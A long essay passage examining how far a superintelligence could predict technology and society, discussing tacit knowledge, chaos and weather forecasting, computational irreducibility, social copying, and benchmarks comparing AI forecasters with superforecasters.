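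A superintelligence could avoid some of this by studying experiments that have happened by accident. When one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbor doesn't, economists compare the two, and a superintelligence might learn more from the comparison than they do. But this works only for policies that somebody has already tried, and there is no record of how people responded to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

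### Skills that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully put into words. The mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines depend on it, and Smith thinks refining rare earths does too. These metals are hard to separate from one another in solution, and separating them cheaply takes many small chemical tricks. Smith says that Chinese refiners have built up these tricks over four decades, and that American and Japanese companies can't quickly match their costs.

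He argues that if a blueprint or a few former employees could reveal how Zeiss works, China would have hacked the company or paid the employees millions. That nobody has stolen this knowledge suggests it is unwritten, but Zeiss might also have kept it secret by guarding it well.

Tacit knowledge affects forecasts of a technology's cost and timing more than forecasts of whether it is possible. Chinese factories already separate rare earths, which shows that it can be done. But a forecaster who wanted to predict what a new American refinery will charge in its fifth year would have to know how many tricks its workers have yet to learn and how quickly they will learn them.

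Smith draws a different conclusion from this than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks AI could use sensors in a factory to find its workers' tricks and to suggest many small improvements. He expects many of these to fail, but asks readers to imagine a company improving its production five times as fast as today. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organization, because companies don't like to share sensitive data and the law sometimes forbids it. Both views could be right, because a refinery that installs the sensors may improve very quickly while a superintelligence elsewhere learns nothing from it.

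### Outcomes that happen only once

Some events can't be tested in advance. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos had to consider whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. As Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) explains, two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into magnesium and helium and release energy, which might set off more collisions and spread the reaction through the air. The physicists correctly calculated that the reaction would die out. *Superintelligence* attributes their confidence to the laws of nuclear reactions, which were fairly simple and well understood.

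Earlier laboratory work had established those laws, so they weren't relying on thought alone. Where nobody had measured a number they needed, they assumed a pessimistic value, as exploratory engineers do. People can often predict an unrepeatable event this way, by testing its parts separately and using theory to combine the results. A superintelligence should be very good at this where the theory is reliable.

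A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose one physicist had put the risk of disaster at 10% and another at one in a million. The first gave the safe outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it almost 100%, so that outcome favors the second physicist by a factor of only about 1.1. People deciding whether to trust a superintelligence about such an event would have to judge its reasoning or its record on other questions.

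The effects of a technology on a whole society happen only once, too. A government can try out self-driving buses in one town, but it can't run the next thirty years of a country twice, with and without them. It also has no well-tested theory for predicting the national result from the town's trial. Arena Magazine raises a smaller case in medicine. If AI designs a different drug for each patient, nobody can put each drug through an ordinary clinical trial, because only one person would take it. Regulators could still test the design method on many patients, but they would have to change their rules to do so, and the magazine doubts that intelligence can supply the political will.

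### Intelligence and physical work as complements

Economists have a standard way to express the idea that thought is of little use without physical work. Two inputs are complements if each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, as with a cook and a recipe. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical production, P, and intelligence production, I. P includes anything that requires a body or a machine on the spot, such as surgery or classroom teaching, and I includes anything people can do entirely through a computer. Total output, Y, is

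Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how important the physical part is, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs replace each other fairly easily if ρ is between 0 and 1, but not if it is below 0, when economists call them gross complements. In that case, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P, so more intelligence eventually adds almost nothing.

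The table shows output for made-up values, with P fixed at 1 and τ at 0.5.

| Amount of intelligence (I) | Output if hard to replace (ρ = −1) | Output if easy to replace (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu think the economy is more like the middle column. They take their main estimate of ρ from research on how easily machines and workers replace each other in manufacturing. They also cite a survey from late 2024, which estimated that generative AI had saved only about 1.4% of working time across the American workforce. But AI was much weaker then, so the small saving doesn't show that intelligence is running into a physical limit.

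The ceiling could also be very high. If ρ is −0.1 instead of −1, the inputs are still gross complements, but the ceiling in the example rises from 2 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. So although returns to intelligence must eventually level off, we know little about how high the ceiling is unless we also know ρ, and an estimate of ρ for factory workers and their machines may not apply well to a superintelligence and its laboratories.

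The formula also treats physical production as fixed, but a superintelligence might increase it by designing better machines. Smith expects AI to control large numbers of robots, and good batteries make robots easier to build. Kording and Marinescu reply that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, far more slowly than the price of AI. But human engineers achieved that decline, and a superintelligence might lower prices faster. Kording and Marinescu accept that returns to intelligence would stay high if technology turned enough physical tasks into virtual ones, for example by replacing laboratory tests with reliable simulations.

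Physical limits can even make some forecasts easier. If regulators insist on ten years of follow-up for a drug, and the trial starts in 2027, a forecaster with no idea what the results will be can still know that nobody will have them in full before 2037.

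## How far chaos, computation and social influence limit any predictor

An experiment can supply a missing fact, but never with perfect precision. Tiny measurement errors are harmless for most purposes, but in a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. They eventually ruin the forecast, even if the forecaster knows every law the system obeys.

A short formula gives the time this takes. Let δ₀ be the error in the measured starting state. After a time t it has grown to about δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

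T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because δ₀ is inside a logarithm, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ. If a forecaster's initial error is now a thousandth of Δ, she has to cut it to a millionth of Δ to forecast twice as far ahead.

### Pinball and better measurements

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers. Each has a radius R of 2 centimeters and stands at least L = 5 centimeters from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits a part of the curved bumper that faces a slightly different way. An error of δ in the path changes that direction by an angle of at least δ/R. The rebound doubles the angle, and by the time the ball reaches the next bumper the error is at least

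(2L/R) · δ = 5δ

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, it reaches 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

In the formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce, so measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely extends the prediction by ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 8.6, bounces. Someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimeter can predict about 3 bounces, and someone who knows it to the width of an atom can predict about 12. The extra precision therefore helps a lot in predicting the eighth bounce but doesn't help in predicting the thirtieth.

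Heninger treats 12 bounces as the limit for any intelligence, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know both an object's position and its speed exactly. That limit is too low for a steel ball, because the principle allows more precision for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the unavoidable error is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat and rough surfaces would make the forecast fail sooner. But the correction supports his main point, since an error some 17 million times smaller than an atom allows only ten more bounces.

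The computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, drew a conclusion about superintelligence from similar calculations. He used a one-line equation:

xₜ = (xₜ₋₁)² − 1.9

Guinn tested how long forecasts last in a system where each value of x is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, x jumps around between −2 and 2 and never settles into a repeating pattern. He treated x as an object's position in meters and counted how many steps a forecast stayed within 50% of the true value. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the forecast lasted 49 steps, and with an error a million times smaller, it lasted 74. Even with an error of the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ meters, which he takes as the smallest distance anyone could measure, it lasted only 3.14 times as long as with the 10⁻¹⁰ meter error. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another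 by gravity, the same reduction in starting error extended the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394, or 5.6 times as long.

Guinn also ran a test in chess, where prediction is hard because there are so many possible continuations. He had the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-finished games while examining more and more positions. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time. Guinn concluded that superintelligent machines would be only "modestly better at predicting and planning the future" than people.

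Guinn's own figures suggest that a modest edge can matter a lot. He says that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. In his experiments with x, the forecaster already knows the equation, and only the measurement varies. Someone who saw just a list of positions could predict little more than that the next one would lie between −2 and 2. A cleverer observer might work out the rule and, with the same instruments, forecast 49 steps ahead. People trying to foresee technology mostly don't know the rule, so extra intelligence could help them much more than it helps in Guinn's tests.

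### Chaos in brains and societies

Heninger's pinball essay is part of a wider investigation that he and Aysja Johnson published for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They were responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything, and so was uncertain of nothing. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson reply that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its future. This puts a low limit on how good any mind that obeys physical law can be at some skills.

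AI Impacts' most important example of chaos is the human brain. *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which people or salamander larvae watched a flashing light. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above 9, its response repeated every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, the whole brain is clearly chaotic, and errors grow substantially within half a second. The evidence for chaos in normal brain activity is mixed, because researchers can't easily tell chaos from noise.

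AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) infers that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This would rule out predicting someone's every thought, but forecasts about technology rarely need that. For example, whether a hospital manager buys a program depends on her budget and her doctors' complaints, which persist for months. AI Impacts accepts that much human behavior is predictable.

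The averages in a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't. If the constant in Guinn's equation is 2 instead of 1.9, mathematicians can show that, in the long run, x is above 1 exactly a third of the time from almost any starting point. Nobody with a realistic measurement could say whether x will be above 1 at step 1,000, but a forecaster can say 33% and expect a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for a blind guess. Similarly, people can't forecast the weather in Paris on a given day three years from now, but they know that July will be warmer than January. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts this and adds that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. It also describes harder cases, in which the averages themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. An economy that keeps acquiring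 new technologies could be one of these.

Another objection is that the argument would also rule out things people already do. People live among the same chaotic systems, yet they plan harvests and have landed on the Moon. As with elections, showing that the world is hard to predict doesn't show that people are near the limit of what can be predicted. AI Impacts says that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at the online forum LessWrong argued that an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, would not be omniscient but would obviously be far above the human level. Readers of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that good players keep the ball away from the bumpers, so a limit on prediction needn't be a limit on skill.

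Knowing that a system is chaotic also doesn't tell us how far ahead it can be predicted, because that depends on λ. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in predicting it take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today grows to only about 150 meters in 10 million years, but becomes as large as the distance to the Sun in 100 million years. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the slow flow of rock inside the Earth, where errors probably take more than 100,000 years to grow much.

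Nobody has a convincing value of λ for technology. The clearest social example in *Chaos in Humans* is traffic, which can flow chaotically on busy roads. There is some evidence of chaos in financial markets, but the investigation treats it skeptically, partly because traders would exploit any pattern and so remove it. The investigation offers no estimate for the spread of an invention. Questions about whether a device can work are even less like pinball, since engineers try to design machines that work despite small errors.

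### The weather

The weather is the best test of these ideas because it is chaotic and forecasters can check their work every day. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew exponentially over this period, but the range of accurate forecasts grew only linearly. Heninger and Johnson suggest that the problem also got exponentially harder, as the formula would imply.

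There may also be a final limit that no measurement could overcome. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as gusts, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features of one size to features twice as large, at the largest scale that matters. In a standard model of turbulence, the step before that takes only 63% as long, the one before that 63% of that, and so on. However tiny the original error, the total time is at most

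5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The 5 days are only an illustration, but the sum shows how a system can be harder to predict than a pinball. Each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last, and the forecast never reaches past a fixed date.

Meteorologists have long put that date at about two weeks. The figure comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists newer estimates. One study found that forecasts for the middle latitudes could reach about 15 days if the starting errors were ten times smaller. Others, with more detailed models, found limits of 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Estimates of even the best-studied limit in forecasting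 have therefore changed as models improved.

Recent AI weather forecasts show that some of the remaining error was reducible. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model operationally in February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model's errors up to 15 days ahead were 5% to 15% lower for most variables than those of the center's physics-based model, which was already the work of some of the world's best forecasters. For rain and snow, the AI model could forecast up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy, a gain that used to take about a decade. Both models start from the same estimate of the current weather, so the AI model's advantage comes from using the evidence better, not from better instruments.

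The success also overturned an earlier claim that forecasting the weather from past data alone was impossible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and base the forecast on what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how the weather changes, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to storms in another. An argument about the limits of any predictor may therefore apply only to one method of predicting.

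Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead the weather might be predictable from an almost ideal starting state. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, on 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating this many times. This reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average. When they adjusted the starting states of a smaller set of forecasts to fit 32 days of weather, those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, almost twice the traditional limit.

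No real forecaster could do this, because the method uses the weather being forecast to choose the starting point. The result could still show that accurate enough measurements would give a month of useful forecasts, but only if the adjustments made the starting states more accurate. They might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

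In a second study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the weather that had occurred. By changing a small set of about 90,000 numbers, they cut the ten-day error by the same 86%. One therefore can't tell from a large improvement in hindsight whether the starting state was wrong, the model was wrong, or the procedure had fitted the weather of those particular days. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

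Another reason for caution is that tiny errors in AI weather models don't show the explosive growth that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. They tested the idea on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned from all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks that saw only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. Some of that difference may arise because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error.

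These results mean that AI models can't be used to determine how long the atmosphere is predictable, since they lack the process that is supposed to limit predictability. But the results are encouraging for forecasters who care only about large features. A model can learn the average effect of gusts on storms without tracking each gust, which keeps errors about individual gusts out of its storm forecasts. A forecaster of technology might likewise do better by ignoring most of what individual buyers and engineers do.

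### Systems with no shortcut

Some systems are hard to predict even when the starting state is known exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility in the 1980s. He studied rows of black and white cells that all change at each step according to a fixed rule. Some of these rules, such as rule 90, allow a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the black cells after a million steps match the odd numbers in a row of Pascal's triangle, so mathematicians can calculate any cell without working through the earlier rows.

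Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if its left neighbor is black or if at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbor) is black, but not if both are true. Yet the pattern looks random, and Wolfram argued that nobody could find the millionth row much faster than by computing all the rows before it. This was still a conjecture in 2019, when he offered $10,000 for a proof that there is no substantial shortcut for computing one column of the pattern.

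If a system is irreducible in this sense, even a superintelligence can't find a shortcut to predicting it. It can still simulate every step on a computer that runs faster than the system does. That is little help with a national economy, where a full simulation would have to include people's brains. As with Kelly's objection to simulations, how much this limits prediction depends on whether forecasts need every detail.

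Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, showed that the coarse behavior of a system can often be predicted without simulating every detail. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the coarser cells would follow exactly. In a longer paper in 2006, they reported finding one for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. These included rule 110, which has some coarse features that are easy to predict, even though it can carry out any calculation a computer can and so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behavior. They found no such coarser rule for the other 16, including rule 30.

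Their result shows that having no shortcut for predicting the details doesn't rule out every forecast. But the predictable features may not be the ones people care about. A block of cells may follow a simple rule because grouping the cells has discarded everything interesting about them. Similarly, one can predict that people in 2100 will own machines without knowing anything useful about those machines.

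### Hard problems and good-enough answers

A related argument concerns problems that may have a shortcut but still require work that grows very quickly with their size. The writer Ramez Naam used chemistry as an example. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, but calculating how molecules behave is still hard because the amount of computation rises so steeply with their size. If a calculation takes 2ⁿ steps for a molecule with n parts, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts. As in the pinball example, a huge improvement adds only a fixed amount.

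Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, replies to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theorems about such problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need in practice. His main example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows so fast with the number of cities that checking them all soon becomes hopeless, yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 cities. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also very hard in this technical sense, but machines play both far better than people do.

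Gwern adds that the theorems don't account for how fast a particular machine is. Two minds can face the same steep increase in difficulty as problems grow, but one can solve much larger problems because it has better software or more hardware. Handling even 20 extra parts could matter if the useful molecules start just above the size people can calculate.

Gwern's reply works better for exploratory engineering than for forecasting chaotic systems. Good-enough answers help a great deal in exploratory engineering, where any workable design will do and an engineer can choose one that is easy to analyze. Someone forecasting a particular chaotic system can't choose an easier one, and a small error in the starting point soon makes the forecast wrong. So Gwern has a strong case against the claim that hard mathematics will keep a superintelligence from finding new inventions, but he doesn't remove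 the limit that chaos puts on how far ahead anyone can predict.

### Songs, posts and families

Adoption depends on people, who watch and copy one another. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, which measured how much this copying affects predictability. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

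Different songs won in different worlds, so quality alone didn't decide success. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. Copying also made the most popular songs more popular, and when the site listed the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere.

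The experiment is unusually good evidence because the researchers could run history several times, which nobody can do with a real technology. It shows that a forecaster who knew everything about the songs would still make large errors. A forecaster who also knew everything about the visitors might avoid them, because different people entered each world in a different order, and their tastes might have explained some of the results. But that forecaster would need an enormous amount of private information, and for a technology she would need it about people who haven't yet heard of the product.

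In a 2016 study, Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would pass on a post on Twitter, using data about its content, its author and the author's earlier posts. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. They then simulated a similar network to see how well a perfect model could do. Prediction could be much better in theory, but even a small error in judging a post's appeal lowered the limit sharply. A superintelligence might judge appeal better than their model did, so it might explain more than half of the variation. But the simulation suggests that it would have to judge appeal almost perfectly to do very well.

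Predicting individual lives has proved harder still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams received thousands of facts about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Their predictions were scored by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning methods were barely more accurate than a simple formula that used four facts about each family.

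This looks like the football result, with sophisticated methods barely beating a crude one. The same doubt applies, because the teams shared the same data. Four thousand families is also a small sample for learning the effects of thousands of variables, so a mind with more knowledge of human life might have done better. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported interviews with 40 of the families. They concluded that we should expect poor predictions for many such outcomes even with large datasets and complex methods, because some of what shapes a life is missing from any survey or happens after it.

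Newer systems can learn from more data. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on the records of millions of people in Denmark. It processes a life as a sequence of events, such as jobs, salaries and diagnoses, much as a language model processes a text as a sequence of words. Life2vec predicted early deaths clearly better than older methods, so some of their error was reducible. But it was still often wrong about individuals.

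Language models do much better at predicting averages. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of 70 US survey experiments. In each, researchers had shown different messages to different groups and measured the effect on their opinions or intentions. The model's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended. This high correlation means the model usually predicted which messages would work better than others, but it could still get the sizes of the effects wrong. The participants also answered alone, so the experiments did not test the copying that made Music Lab unpredictable.

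### Which technology wins

Whether individual unpredictability matters for a technology depends on how much its buyers copy one another. Suppose 5,000 hospitals each have a 30% chance of buying a scan-reading program, and each decides independently. Nobody can know what a particular hospital will do, but the share that buys will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%, because the errors in predicting individual hospitals cancel out. Those errors may not cancel out if the hospitals copy one another.

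Copying can be modeled with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same color, and this is repeated many times. Each draw represents a new customer, whose chance of choosing either of two rival products equals that product's share of existing users. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, but before the first draw every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The economist W. Brian Arthur used models of this kind in the 1980s to explain how small early events can lead one of two similar technologies to take over a market.

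If those events are really random, no forecaster can predict the winner at the start. But the uncertainty shrinks as draws accumulate. If 60% of the balls are red after 100 draws, the final share of red will probably be between 50% and 70%. A forecaster who notices the early customers sooner than others, or who can tell how strongly people are copying, then has an advantage. Real products also differ in quality, which makes some outcomes much more likely than others, as it did for the best and worst songs in Music Lab.

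Only the split between red and blue in the urn is uncertain, because the total number of balls grows by exactly one with each draw. Real markets are less regular, but the same difference applies to the scan readers. A good forecaster might be confident that most hospitals will use one by a certain year but have very little idea which company will sell it to them.

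## What AI forecasters show about the limit

Chaos and copying make some forecasting error irreducible, but we can't tell from them how much of the best human forecasters' error is of that kind. One way to find out is to test whether a different kind of forecaster can do better with the same information. Language models have recently become good enough for this comparison.

### From a question to a probability

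An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one of the leading systems, built by the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It collects recent articles and discards any that are out of date or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

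In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried a similar system from the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that the United States doesn't count colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since all three could draw on the same public information.

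Simpler systems also work. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of a Metaculus contest, the site's own bots search the news and then follow a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. It adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot does this five times and combines the results.

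*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and about 80 outside sources, identifies what helps most. In one live test, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. In the fall 2025 contest, prizewinning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. Many systems also correct their final probabilities with a formula:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

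The developer chooses a and b to fit earlier questions whose answers are known. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, which suits a system that is usually too cautious. This correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

The same review casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they were based on tests using past events. A model may have been trained on text about those events, and telling it to ignore what it read doesn't work. A search engine can also return articles written after the event. Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid both problems.

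### ForecastBench

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions (such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average), which a program writes from published statistics. The other half are market questions (such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030), which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

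The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer models answer different ones, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose a market gives an event a 70% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. Her squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so her adjusted score is −0.05. If she gives 90% to another event that the market had at 95%, and it happens, her squared error is smaller, at 0.01, but her adjusted score is worse, at +0.0075. For dataset questions, the institute estimates each question's difficulty from how well everyone who answered it did.

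*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The paper fitted a straight line to the scores of successive models and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

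In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi's system scored below the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 41% of the time. The data also didn't show a clear difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI to do so. These systems had search and other aids, while the models in the October comparison mostly used simple prompts and had no access to news, so part of the gain came from better procedures rather than better models.

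The institute now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the index values for October 2026. The last column of the table converts them back to Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
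| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters' score seems to have worsened from 0.081 to 0.097 in a year, although they made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces a similar change on the market questions, where the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months. The index fell because the institute sets the scale by the average difficulty of all the questions, and newer questions were harder. Readers can therefore compare only scores published on the same day, and can't infer a plateau or a rise in performance directly from the index.

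### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams are more accurate, and they rarely updated their forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company says that about eight people answered each question, while even its smallest projects use at least 16 people, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives.

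Its other main complaint is that many of the questions suit machines. Dataset questions reward looking up statistics, and developers now know where the questions come from. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time" and that the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters, and new dataset questions, for fall 2026. In response to the objection about data-heavy questions, it says an AI system now also leads on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment expects little from a new round if the superforecasters again work alone.

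Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies particularly to teams. Superforecasters working alone under time pressure are easier to beat than teams, so even a clear AI win on ForecastBench wouldn't refute the prediction.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same new questions, on subjects such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines each team's forecasts, and calculates

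score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
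| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

If the teams had been equally good last summer, luck would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove they were equal. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been clearly worse or slightly better. Luck could also easily explain the improvement from spring to summer, so it isn't evidence that the bots have plateaued or that they will keep improving.

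The best individual forecasters in the contest are still human. Four professionals beat every bot last summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help much because the weaker ones lower its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

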